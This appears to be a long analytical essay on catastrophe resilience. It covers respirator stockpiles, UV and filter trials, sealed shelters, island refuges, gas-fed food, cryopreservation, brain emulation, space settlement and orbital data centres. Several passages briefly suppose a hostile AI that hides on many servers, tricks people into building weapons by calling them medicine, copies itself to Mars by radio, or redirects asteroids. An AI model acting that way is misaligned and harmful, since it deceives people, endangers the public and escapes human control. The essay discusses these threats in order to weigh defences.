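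Governments have mostly stockpiled disposable masks instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that the 540 million disposable N95 masks in the US national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted the country's 50 million essential workers about 10 days. One reusable respirator can replace hundreds of disposable masks, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). N95s may also protect too little. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, cites an analysis that found N95s would not keep indoor workers safe in a pandemic of a disease as contagious as measles.

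*The Four Pillars* cites studies suggesting that the United States could keep its infrastructure from collapsing by protecting 12 to 45 million workers while everyone else stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie knew of no large government orders for them except one from the US Department of Defense. ASPR (2026), the US agency that manages the national stockpile, reported in July that the stockpile's budget had not kept pace with the supplies it is supposed to hold.

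Respirators muffle speech, collect moisture and don't seal over a beard. Snyder-Beattie says that researchers still need to check how well respirators fit after eight or ten hours of work. People also have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep, so they need somewhere with clean air.

The evidence on cleaning indoor air is mixed. Ultraviolet light kills airborne microbes in laboratories, but two recent trials in care homes show how hard it is to measure the benefit in ordinary life. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four Australian homes and switched them on and off in six-week periods. There were 227 respiratory infections with the devices on and 248 with them off, a reduction of about 9% that could easily be chance. A further analysis of the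 trend over 110 weeks found 12.2% fewer infections a week, but the researchers added it after the trial had run longer than planned.

A Danish trial used far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that is safer for skin and eyes, so lamps can shine on occupied rooms. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared ten homes without lamps to one with lamps in its common rooms and one with lamps in the bedrooms too. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home that also had them in bedrooms had 31% fewer, but that result was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

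Adding lamps is unlikely to make them work less well, and Kristensen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of bias or chance. They did not assign the homes at random, the home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms every day, and the paper lists the lamp manufacturer among its affiliations. A larger French trial, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, should give a clearer answer about ordinary ultraviolet light. Researchers installed 848 devices in 12 homes and fitted some with hidden filters that block the light, so nobody there could tell which ones worked.

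Air filters don't make a normal room safe either. Mass General Brigham's *HEPA Purifiers Alone May Not Be Enough in Schools* reports that children's exposure to respiratory viruses stayed high in classrooms with purifiers. But the pupils shared a room and breathed out viruses all day. In an emergency, most people would stay at home, where the filters would only have to clean the air coming in from outside.

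Laboratories already keep mice without working immune systems alive in this way, using plastic enclosures and filtered air. Snyder-Beattie's team has looked into whether households could do something similar with furnace fans and filters made from fibreglass insulation. This might work for many homes, but so far only in theory. *The Four Pillars* estimates that testing such methods and writing a guide would cost $5 to 10 million a year.

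### How much time early detection buys

People will wear masks only if they know there is something to avoid. A disease that spread for months before making anyone ill could infect most of the world unnoticed. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US project, tries to detect such diseases by sequencing genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 places. Snyder-Beattie expected that it could detect a new pathogen before about 1% of a population had been infected, which he called "not very good".

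If infections double every three days, a disease takes about 17 days to go from infecting 1% of people to infecting half of them. Detecting it at 0.1% would give 27 days, but would require roughly ten times as much sequencing. Neither is long enough to develop a vaccine, since even the ambitious international target is 100 days. There might be time to hand out stockpiled respirators, but not to manufacture them.

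### Sealed shelters

Mirror bacteria might live in soil and dust, so staying away from other people would not be enough. *A Mirror Bio Shelter Might Cost as Little as $10,000* describes a plastic bubble that stands inside a barn or warehouse. Fans push air in through several filters in a row, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any small hole. The designer, who plans to sell such shelters, estimates that materials for six people would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per person. The estimate includes a year's food and a power supply, but not labour.

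The designer assumes that the outside air always holds ten million microbes per cubic metre, as in the worst dust storms, and that a single mirror bacterium would kill everyone inside. At a generous 40 cubic metres of air per person per day, six people would need 87,600 cubic metres a year, containing about 880 billion microbes. To keep the annual risk below 1%, the filters could let through only about one in 100 trillion. In tests at the Los Alamos laboratory, filters in a row let through one in a trillion on average.

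To shelter 10,000 people for a year, a government would need 1,667 of these shelters and about $77 million in materials. If the filters worked as designed, about 15 shelters would become contaminated. If the filters only matched the Los Alamos average, more than half the shelters would become contaminated, and about 4,200 people would survive. The real outcome could be much better, because the air would not be that dirty all year.

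A respirator for each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $400 billion at today's price of about $50, or $80 billion at the $10 that Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident of reaching. Spread over a 20-year shelf life, $80 billion is $4 billion a year. If a government spent the $80 billion on shelters instead, it could buy materials for about 10 million people, or 0.13% of the world's population.

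But the respirators might not be enough against mirror bacteria. In the shelter designer's worst case, someone outdoors would breathe in about two million microbes a day even through a respirator that blocks 99% of them. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that real concentrations would be low enough for such a respirator to keep people alive.

People in shelters also depend on people outside. The designer hopes governments will protect power workers so that the grid stays up, and says shelters only help if someone eventually finds a way for people to live outside again. The bomb shelters in Switzerland and Finland, which also keep out biological and chemical agents, have the same limitation. They have room for nearly everyone in both countries, which is only about 0.2% of the world's population.

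### Islands and food without sunlight

Some people already live in places that would be easier to defend. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared the location, population, resources and society of 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. Their follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, added more factors and looked at how islands had coped with the start of the covid-19 pandemic. On a scale from 0 to 1, Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

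Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that the ranking did not cover how fast each country could close its borders. This speed might matter more than any factor the ranking did cover, since one infected traveller could be enough to start an outbreak.

The same islands also seem to be fairly good refuges in a nuclear winter. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) adds the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to the top three. But Boyd and Wilson warn that New Zealand's society could break down rapidly if trade stopped, even with enough food, because its energy supply is precarious and it can't manufacture some essential parts. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters, and found no country that could withstand all of these disasters.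 Australia did best, but it would also need trade.

Countries with less farmland or more people would need other food. Some bacteria feed on natural gas, and companies already grow them in tanks to make fish feed. Snyder-Beattie asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at the worst time of year and could never grow again. The researcher found that these bacteria could feed the whole US population for 500 years, using about 15% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity. The equipment would cost around $500 billion, or about $1,500 per person.

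The United States would have about 18 months to build it, because it stores a lot of grain that normally feeds animals. Many European countries have closer to six months of food, and poorer countries often have less. Jehn and colleagues mention faster options, such as converting paper mills and breweries to make food. All of these need working factories and a power supply, so they would help much more after an eruption than after a war that had destroyed the grid.

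| Measure | Main danger | Who it could cover | How long it lasts | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | Airborne disease | Everyone | 20 years in storage | $10–50 |
| Food from natural gas | Loss of crops or sunlight | The US population, perhaps more | Centuries | About $1,500 |
| Sealed shelters | Pathogens in air and soil | Thousands to millions | About a year without new supplies | About $7,700 in materials |
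| Refuges in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland | Disease elsewhere, some nuclear winters | About 34 million people | As long as fuel and spare parts last | No estimate |

Respirators and new sources of food could save most people. Shelters and islands are mainly a way to save the species and would do little for the 99% of people outside them.

### Accidents and adversaries

Unlike a laboratory accident, an attacker can study defences such as vaccines and drugs and look for ways around them. Soviet scientists made plague that resisted 16 antibiotics, and Australian researchers who added one gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, found that it killed even vaccinated mice. The attacker's costs can also be far lower than the defender's. Snyder-Beattie compares the more than $1 billion that the United States spent on smallpox vaccine with the roughly $100,000 it cost a researcher to make horsepox,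 a similar virus.

Filters are much harder to get around because they catch particles physically, so changing a microbe's genes doesn't help it get through. Detection is somewhere in between, because an attacker could rewrite a virus's genetic sequence so that nobody recognised it. *The Four Pillars* argues that AI able to disguise a virus this way should also be able to spot the disguise, as checking is generally easier than creating. That seems plausible, but defenders would have to keep checking everywhere, because an attacker would need to succeed only once.

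The plan also assumes that somebody stops the attacker after the first release. That is reasonable for a terrorist group, because the whole world would be hunting it. Snyder-Beattie admits that an AI hidden on many servers would be harder to stop, and might trick people into making new weapons by telling them they were making medicine. The AI could also use cyberattacks or drones, which a respirator doesn't protect against.

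Shelters and islands would protect people poorly against an AI that kept attacking. A drone could puncture a plastic bubble, and a power cut would stop its fans. Isolation protects an island from germs as long as nobody brings them there, but an attacker could, and Boyd and Wilson's list is public. Shelters and islands protect much better against accidents and natural disasters.

Stockpiles might still prevent some attacks. Snyder-Beattie suggests that an AI would have less reason to release a pathogen if most people could survive it. But the stockpiles would have to be in place beforehand. An AI could design a pathogen far faster than factories could produce billions of masks, so even a smarter AI on the human side might not make up for a late start.

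### Storing people for later

All these measures leave the human body as it is. A more radical idea is to store people by cryopreservation until the danger has passed. Technicians cool tissue to about −196 °C, where chemical reactions practically stop. Ice would damage cells, so technicians first replace much of the water with chemicals that harden like glass.

Cold storage works well for very small things. A boy born in July 2025 had spent about 30 years as a frozen embryo. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that rats survived on transplanted rat kidneys that had been stored for up to 100 days. In 2025 Alexander German and colleagues reported that slices of mouse brain had recovered their electrical activity after storage. Whole human bodies are far harder to cool and warm evenly without cracking them. Companies have stored several hundred people since 1967, all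 after legal death, and by late 2026 nobody had revived any of them.

Even if revival worked, storage would be an expensive way to save most people. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 per person, one of the lowest prices. At that price, storing 8 billion people would cost $224 trillion, about twice the world's annual economic output. Frozen embryos are much cheaper and could help the species survive, but they would save nobody now alive, and they would need women to carry them and adults to raise the children.

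Stored people would also be easier to harm in some ways than people who are awake. They can't run away or defend themselves, and someone has to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen. In 1979 it emerged that nine bodies had thawed in a vault in Chatsworth, California, after the man in charge ran out of money.

### Emulating brains

Brain emulation would go further. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy could have backups in several places and would not need air or food.

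By late 2026 nobody had mapped every neuron and connection in a human brain, let alone emulated one. In 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Scanning one cubic millimetre of human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, and the whole brain is more than a million times larger.

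A map of the wiring might also leave out something essential, such as the chemistry that changes the strength of each connection. In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it is that a well-preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation. The median answer was about 40%.

Whether the person would survive is a separate question. Someone revived from storage would have the same body and brain, so the main worry is whether their memories had lasted. With an emulation, as with Parfit's replica on Mars, people would dispute whether it was the same person or only a copy. Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious, either. If it weren't, people who moved into computers would die and be replaced by very good imitations.

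Few people seem to want either option. Cryopreservation has been on sale for almost 60 years, and only a few thousand people have signed up. The price and the poor odds explain some of this, so better technology might change people's minds. But others object on religious grounds or don't want to wake up without their families. If a government forced them into storage or onto a server, many of them would regard that as killing.

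Emulated people would also have the weaknesses of software. They would stop running in a power cut, they might all share a security flaw, and whoever controlled the servers could copy, alter or delete them.

### Hardening data centres too

The owners of digital agents can also spend money on protection. They can put data centres underground, add metal walls against electromagnetic pulses, and keep spare servers in other countries. Such protection does more for agents than for people, because a model survives if one copy of its weights and one site able to run it survive, whereas every person needs their own respirator. A disk that can hold the weights of a one-terabyte model costs about as much as two respirators. A server to run the model costs several hundred thousand dollars, but putting a few in a bunker could preserve the model, whereas a bunker for people protects only those inside.

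Respirators and filters would reduce people's risk of disease, which computers don't face, so they could narrow that gap between people and digital agents. Both can be better defended against bombs and power cuts, and the gap there could stay the same or grow. Some protection would be shared, since a bunker with its own power supply and filtered air can hold both servers and the people who look after them.

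## Settling other worlds: how far dispersal would help

Shelters and islands are all on Earth, so a catastrophe that ruined the whole planet could defeat all of them. Some people therefore want to settle other worlds as insurance. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) collects well-known statements of the idea. Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, wants life on several planets in case of a catastrophe on Earth. The physicist Stephen Hawking suggested that humanity could face extinction if it did not colonise space within 100 years.

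The argument has three premises:

- some disasters that could kill everyone on Earth would not reach other worlds
- people living on those worlds would survive there
- they could then carry on without anything from Earth.

### What distance stops

The first premise is clearly true of asteroids and supervolcanoes. It is also mostly true of pandemics, because the journey acts as a quarantine. A fuel-efficient trip to Mars takes about 259 days, and symptoms of a disease like influenza would appear long before arrival. A disease as slow as untreated HIV might go unnoticed for the whole trip, and mirror bacteria could travel in cargo.

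Software travels much faster than people. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a faulty update could arrive within half an hour. In 2024 NASA's Psyche probe sent data to Earth by laser at 25 million bits a second from 226 million kilometres away. At that rate, sending the weights of a one-terabyte model would take less than four days. An unaligned AI on Earth could therefore reach a settlement months before any ship, if computers there accepted its messages and were powerful enough to run it.

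| Hazard on Earth | Would distance protect settlers? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Yes | It hits one planet |
| Supervolcano | Yes | The ash and cooling affect only Earth |
| Most pandemics | Mostly | Travellers spend months in isolation |
| Mirror bacteria | Only if nobody brings them | They could survive on equipment or in people |
| War | Partly | The same governments may own the settlements |
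| Faulty shared software | Hardly | Updates arrive within minutes |
| Hostile AI | Hardly | It can send copies of itself, or robots |

In the formula for shared causes, distance makes c very small for an asteroid but barely changes it for a bad update. Settlers could reduce c for bad updates by refusing updates from Earth and writing their own software, but they would lose Earth's help in finding flaws. A computer failure would also endanger them more than most people on Earth, because people on Mars would need computer-controlled machines to clean their air.

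*Space settlement and the time of perils* defends dispersal against the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad argues that if humanity faces many serious risks, removing one adds little to its expected future, because another will probably end humanity anyway. Settlement is attractive on this view because it might reduce many risks at once. But the table suggests that settlement protects least against hostile AI, which many people who worry about extinction consider the greatest risk.

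### Air and water in a sealed habitat

The best-known test of closed life support is Biosphere 2, an airtight building of 1.27 hectares in Arizona. Eight people lived inside from September 1991 to September 1993 and grew about four-fifths of their food. All the pollinating insects died, and oxygen in the air fell from 20.9% to about 14.5% over 16 months, so the operators had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil had consumed the oxygen, and the building's concrete had absorbed much of the carbon dioxide they gave off, so the plants could not turn it back into oxygen.

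Later trials used smaller, more tightly controlled systems. In Beijing, two groups of four volunteers took turns living in a sealed facility called Lunar Palace 1 for a total of 370 days, ending in May 2018. The researchers reported that the system recycled about 98% of the materials the crew needed. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of the water it collects, but its food and spare parts come from Earth.

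Small losses add up in a large settlement. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) calculated that if 1,000 people each used four kilograms of water a day and the system recovered 98% of it, they would still have to replace 29 tonnes a year. A breakdown would also leave them little time. If they shared 100,000 cubic metres of sealed air and the equipment that removes carbon dioxide stopped, the gas's concentration would rise tenfold in about 16 hours. Oxygen would run down more slowly, taking almost five days to fall by a seventh.

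On Mars, settlers could get oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. An experiment on the Perseverance rover made up to 12 grams an hour this way. A thousand people use about 35 kilograms an hour, nearly 3,000 times as much.

### Radiation, gravity and childbirth

Mars has a thin atmosphere and no global magnetic field, so far more cosmic radiation reaches the ground than on Earth. Turyshev uses measurements from NASA's Curiosity rover to put the surface dose at 232 millisieverts a year, nearly 100 times the average natural dose on Earth. Someone who stayed outdoors would reach NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in about two and a half years. A dose spread over that long would raise the risk of cancer but would not cause radiation sickness.

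Soil can block most of the radiation. To cut the dose to 10 millisieverts a year, settlers would need about 6.3 tonnes of soil above every square metre of living space, a layer roughly four metres thick. That is 157 tonnes per person if each has 25 square metres. Machines moving 100 tonnes a day would need more than four years to cover a settlement of 1,000 people. Residents could spend only 272 hours a year outside to stay within the limit.

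Shielding habitats with soil would not protect settlers from low gravity. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity and the Moon about 17%. In one experiment in orbit, mice in centrifuges that simulated 67% of Earth's gravity kept normal muscle function, but those at 33% were only partly protected. Mars's gravity lies between these levels, and nobody has tested it directly. In other experiments, mice that spent 25 or 26 days at lunar gravity had almost 30% less spongy bone in their thighs than mice on the ground. Human bone also recovers slowly. In a study of 17 astronauts, nine had not fully regained the density of their shin bones a year after returning to Earth.

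A rotating habitat could imitate Earth's gravity. At two turns a minute, the living quarters would have to be 224 metres from the centre. Engineers could put two cabins at opposite ends of a long cable instead of building an enormous wheel. Turyshev thinks they could test this within 10 to 20 years.

Reproduction is the least understood problem. No woman has been pregnant in space. Mouse embryos have developed for four days on the space station, and mouse sperm stored there for almost six years produced healthy-looking offspring after it came back to Earth. These results cover only the first steps. Female mice that spent 42 days in orbit could conceive soon after they returned, but their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups. Radiation, weightlessness or the stress of launch and landing could be the cause. *Microgravity impairs endocrine signaling and reproductive health of women*, a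 review of the evidence, describes a "severe paucity of data".

The second premise is therefore plausible for adults who stay a few years in a well-supplied base. Nobody knows whether it holds for families. If children could not grow up healthy at 38% of Earth's gravity, a settlement on the surface of Mars would last one generation.

### Carrying on without Earth

The third premise is the hardest to meet. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight about every 26 months, so if one delivery fails, settlers might wait 52 months between arrivals. Many of their medicines could expire in that time. Of the 91 space station medicines with recorded shelf lives in 2023, 54 had a labelled life of 36 months or less. Medicines don't become useless on the day they expire, but cartridges for the station's blood analyser last only six months.

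Machines wear out too. In Turyshev's example, a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year needs about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment each year, or 1.8 tonnes per person. Making all of it locally would raise the settlement's electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. The settlers would also have to replace the machines used to make this equipment. They could store a few years of spare parts, but that would only delay the need to make replacements.

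Estimates of the smallest lasting settlement vary widely because researchers have studied different problems. In 2020 Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people on Mars might have enough working hours to produce everything they needed. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi found that 98 people could sustain a healthy population through a 6,300-year voyage to another star, if the crew followed strict rules about who had children with whom. Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000 people for a voyage of about 150 years, partly to allow for a catastrophe on the way.

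The genetic minimum for a settlement's population is fairly low. Turyshev calculates that an effective population of about 390 would keep the increase in inbreeding below 5% over 40 generations, and that about 1,990 would keep it below 1%.

Labour probably matters more. Keeping one job staffed day and night takes about five full-time workers, so a settlement with 60 working adults could staff 12 such jobs if they did nothing else. The chipmaker TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and it buys its machines and chemicals from other companies. A small settlement could make bricks and bread, but making its own computer chips would take a very large population or very capable robots.

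*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) warns that simply putting colonies on Mars would leave them dependent on Earth, and proposes building robotic industry in space first to provide the factories. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes storing knowledge on the Moon, but accepts that settlers could use it to restart civilisation only if they had the energy, manufacturing and spacecraft to do so.

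A settlement that becomes independent after the disaster is also too late. Suppose the chance of losing everyone on Earth is 1% over the next century, and a settlement able to survive alone would do so 90% of the time. If the settlement were independent from the start, it would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If it took 30 years to become independent, it would offer no protection for the first 30% of the century, so the reduction would be 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63 points. If it took 80 years, the reduction would be 0.18 points. Turyshev, who made the 30-year calculation, says nobody can yet predict when an independent population will exist in space.

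### A refuge on Earth instead

Even a badly damaged Earth would probably be easier to live on than Mars. After an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would still have breathable air, normal gravity and plenty of water. People in bunkers would need stored food and heat, but not a pressurised building.

A refuge on Earth is also far cheaper than one in space. NASA spends roughly $3 billion a year on the International Space Station, which usually has a crew of seven, or about $430 million per person. The materials for a sealed shelter on Earth, with a year's food, might cost $7,700 per person. Even if living in space became 1,000 times cheaper, it would still cost more than 50 times as much as the shelter. Preventing a disaster may be cheaper still. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a probe into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 33 minutes, which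 suggests people could deflect a dangerous asteroid if they found it early enough.

The reply is that people in a bunker on Earth would still be exposed to threats outside it. Mirror bacteria could persist in the soil for longer than the bunker's food lasted, and a hostile government or AI could dig the people out. Nick D and Rob S (2019) agreed that humanity should build closed "lifeboats" where people could survive a catastrophe, but disagreed about whether to start on Earth or go straight to other worlds, which would bring other benefits.

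Turyshev offers a way to compare a settlement in space with a protective measure on Earth. Let p be the chance of a disaster that would otherwise end humanity, q the chance that the settlement would survive it, and e the chance that the measure on Earth would save humanity instead. The settlement's advantage is p(q − e). Suppose q is 0.9, e is 0.5, and the settlement's extra cost is one-thousandth of the value people place on avoiding extinction. The settlement is then worth the extra money only if p is above 0.25%. If q is 0.6 instead, p has to be above 1%. If q is no higher than e, the more expensive settlement is never worth it as insurance.

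The comparison depends on the hazard. For a nuclear winter, e is probably high, because stored food and islands could save many people. For mirror bacteria that spread worldwide, e might be low and q higher, which is perhaps the best case for leaving Earth. A hostile AI could also make e low, but it would lower q too. A base on Mars would be hard to hide, because its heat would stand out on such a cold planet.

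### Spaceflight in late 2026

People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but nobody has spent more than about three days on the Moon. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around it on NASA's Artemis II mission, the first people to go there in more than half a century. ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026) reports that the next mission, in the summer of 2027, will stay in Earth orbit to practise docking with two lunar landers. NASA plans to land two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in 2028 and wants to build a base near the Moon's south pole.

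SpaceX's Starship, the rocket Musk wants to use for settlement, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, though Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) reports that the company cut the flight short for safety. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, writes that Starship must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars.

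Musk has pushed back his dates for Mars. According to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), he now hopes to land a Starship there, without a crew, in five to six years. In February he said SpaceX would concentrate on a city on the Moon, which might take less than 10 years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars. His past dates for Mars have been far too early, and a city that depended on deliveries from Earth would not protect humanity against a catastrophe that stopped them.

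### Machines are already there

Machines have reached every planet in the solar system. Two NASA rovers are working on Mars, Psyche is on its way to the asteroid belt, and Voyager 1 sent data from beyond the planets more than 45 years after its launch. None of these needed air, food or a way home. These missions are evidence of how well machines travel, but the processors on board are far too weak to run a large AI model, so digital agents have not yet made such trips.

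Companies are trying to put AI computers into orbit. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one of Nvidia's H100 chips and ran a small language model on it. It raised another $250 million in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*). Google launched its first test satellite for Project Suncatcher on 1 October. It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four AI chips (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). Google will run experiments on it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*).

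SpaceX has the largest plans. On 25 November the US government allowed it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Digital Journal, 2026, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*). Nvidia then announced a computing platform for these satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). The planned network was still far from operating in late 2026, and nearly all AI ran on the ground.

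Orbit is attractive for its solar power. A satellite in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and each square metre facing the sun receives about 1,360 watts. Solar panels that turned a quarter of this into electricity would need to cover 42 square metres to run one DGX B200 server. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 0.3 square kilometres of panels, or roughly 40 football pitches.

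Although space is cold, satellites are hard to cool because there is no air to carry heat away. They have to give it off as infrared radiation from large panels. A panel at 27 °C sheds about 830 watts per square metre if both sides face empty space, so one DGX B200 would need about 17 square metres. Hotter panels can be smaller, but the chips then run hotter too. Sunlight and heat from the Earth also make cooling harder.

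Google's tests suggest that AI chips could tolerate the radiation in low orbit for several years, but no technician can replace a chip that fails. A repair robot would use a lot of fuel to travel between satellites whose orbits are tilted differently. According to Turyshev, tilting an orbit by 10 degrees requires a velocity change of 1.34 kilometres a second. Companies will probably replace whole satellites instead, as SpaceX does with its Starlink internet satellites after about five years.

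An orbital data centre could keep running through an earthquake or blackout on Earth, but it would not last long without industry there. Once its fuel ran out, a satellite in low orbit would eventually fall back into the atmosphere. A single event in orbit can also damage many satellites at once. Electrons from the Starfish Prime nuclear test in 1962 stayed trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and damaged about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

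### Would dispersal widen the gap?

In the next few decades, sending AI agents to other worlds would probably be easier than settling humans there. A DGX B200 server weighs about 142 kilograms. Even if solar panels and radiators made it five times as heavy, it would weigh about 0.7 tonnes, less than half the weight of the new equipment that Turyshev's settlement needs for each resident every year. The server also doesn't need a return trip, proof that it can reproduce or anyone's consent. Once computers are in place, an operator can send a new model to them by radio.

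Electricity gives machines less of an advantage. The settlement uses 11.8 kilowatts per person before it makes any of its own equipment, while a DGX B200 server uses about 14.3 kilowatts and can run many AI instances at once. Power needs alone would not rule people out. The expensive differences are people's needs for food, air pressure, shielding and gravity, and the years it takes to raise children.

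Neither humans nor AI agents would have a true refuge in space until they could survive there without Earth. Cotra thinks AI will probably be self-sufficient within ten years. If so, robots could be running their own industry on the Moon before any human settlement could survive alone. Lee thinks it will take much longer, in which case satellites and settlers would both depend on Earth for decades.

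Capable robots would also help people. They could pile up soil, grow food and make spare parts before the first families arrived, so an aligned AI might shorten the wait for a safe settlement, though not the length of a human childhood. Settlers would have to wait at least 20 years after the first birth to find out whether people born on Mars can have healthy children of their own, a test that has no equivalent for machines.

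## Attack and defence between settlements in space

Distance protects a settlement in space from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption on Earth, but not necessarily from an enemy. Whether settlements would be safe from one another depends partly on cost. Attack has the advantage over defence if destroying a settlement costs less than protecting or replacing it.

Satellites are a present-day example. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failed satellite with an SM-3 missile, a type that costs $10 million or more. A Starlink satellite costs SpaceX roughly $1 million, so shooting them down one at a time would probably cost an enemy more than replacing them would cost SpaceX. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance near Earth towards defence.

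A space settlement's defences have to stop nearly everything, because nobody can replace its people the way a company can replace a satellite. If interceptors stop 99% of incoming projectiles and an attacker fires 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

One hit would not always kill everyone. If 1,000 people shared 100,000 cubic metres of sealed air and an explosion tore a hole of one square metre, the pressure would halve in about six minutes and fall to a quarter in 12, when people without an oxygen supply would soon pass out. With a hole ten centimetres across, the pressure would take about a day to fall to a quarter, long enough to find and patch the hole. Airtight doors would slow the loss, and the thick soil that protects settlers on Mars from radiation would also stop small fragments.

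### The deflection dilemma

Any technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. According to Open Forum's *Planet wars*, two writers proposed a "planetoid bomb" of this kind in 1964 as the ultimate deterrent. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) argued that the danger of misuse made it unwise to build asteroid defences before anyone needed them. The problem later became known as the deflection dilemma.

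Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would release 100,000 megatons, end farming and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the chance of such an impact in the next century at only one in a few thousand. Astronomers would probably see the asteroid decades ahead, so people could wait until then to build a defence. If people built one earlier, a dictator or a fanatic might misuse it. Sagan and Ostro could not put a number on that risk, but thought it was probably much higher than the risk of a natural impact.

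They calculated that nuclear bombs totalling about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. An asteroid one kilometre wide hitting at 20 kilometres a second would release roughly 60,000 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of those bombs. Few of the asteroids known in 1994 would ever pass close enough to use, but Sagan and Ostro expected that a full catalogue would let an attacker find a suitable one within a few years. Astronomers have since found more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids of this size.

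Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that making an asteroid miss is much easier than making it hit. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres. Ignoring gravity, a push of 2 centimetres a second, made ten years ahead, would shift an asteroid's path by that distance. To hit the Earth with an asteroid that would have passed a million kilometres away, an attacker would have to push it about 160 times as hard, and an error of 0.6% would make it miss. A defender could undo years of the attacker's work with a small push, if there is still time. With only a month left, the defender's push would have to be about 2.4 metres a second, and Sagan and Ostro warned that a single push of more than about one metre a second would break up an asteroid.

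Sagan and Ostro thought that aiming an asteroid was harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. That is plausible for an asteroid that would pass very close to the target anyway, but not for most asteroids.

Founders Pledge adds that asteroids are poor weapons for a government that wants to win a war, because they would kill its own citizens and take months to arrive, and an enemy would see them coming. Anyone able to move one could make biological weapons more cheaply. These are good reasons for a state on Earth to choose another weapon, but they apply much less to an AI whose machines are on other worlds and which does not care what happens to the Earth.

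### One kilogram at a tenth of the speed of light

A much smaller object can do great damage if it moves fast enough. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. One kilogram at a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres a second, therefore carries:

½ × 1 × (3 × 10⁷)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

This is equal to about 108 kilotons of TNT, or about seven Hiroshima bombs.

The attacker has to supply at least as much energy as the projectile carries, which is 126 million kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A large nuclear reactor produces that much in about five days, and it would cost $12.6 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real methods would waste most of the energy. If a laser pushed a perfectly reflecting sail to this speed, the light would need to carry about ten times the energy the sail gained, so the electricity would cost at least $126 million per kilogram. Power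 losses in the laser and the expense of building it would add to that. A chemical rocket would need more fuel than there is matter in the observable universe. The fastest spacecraft, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached less than 1% of this speed.

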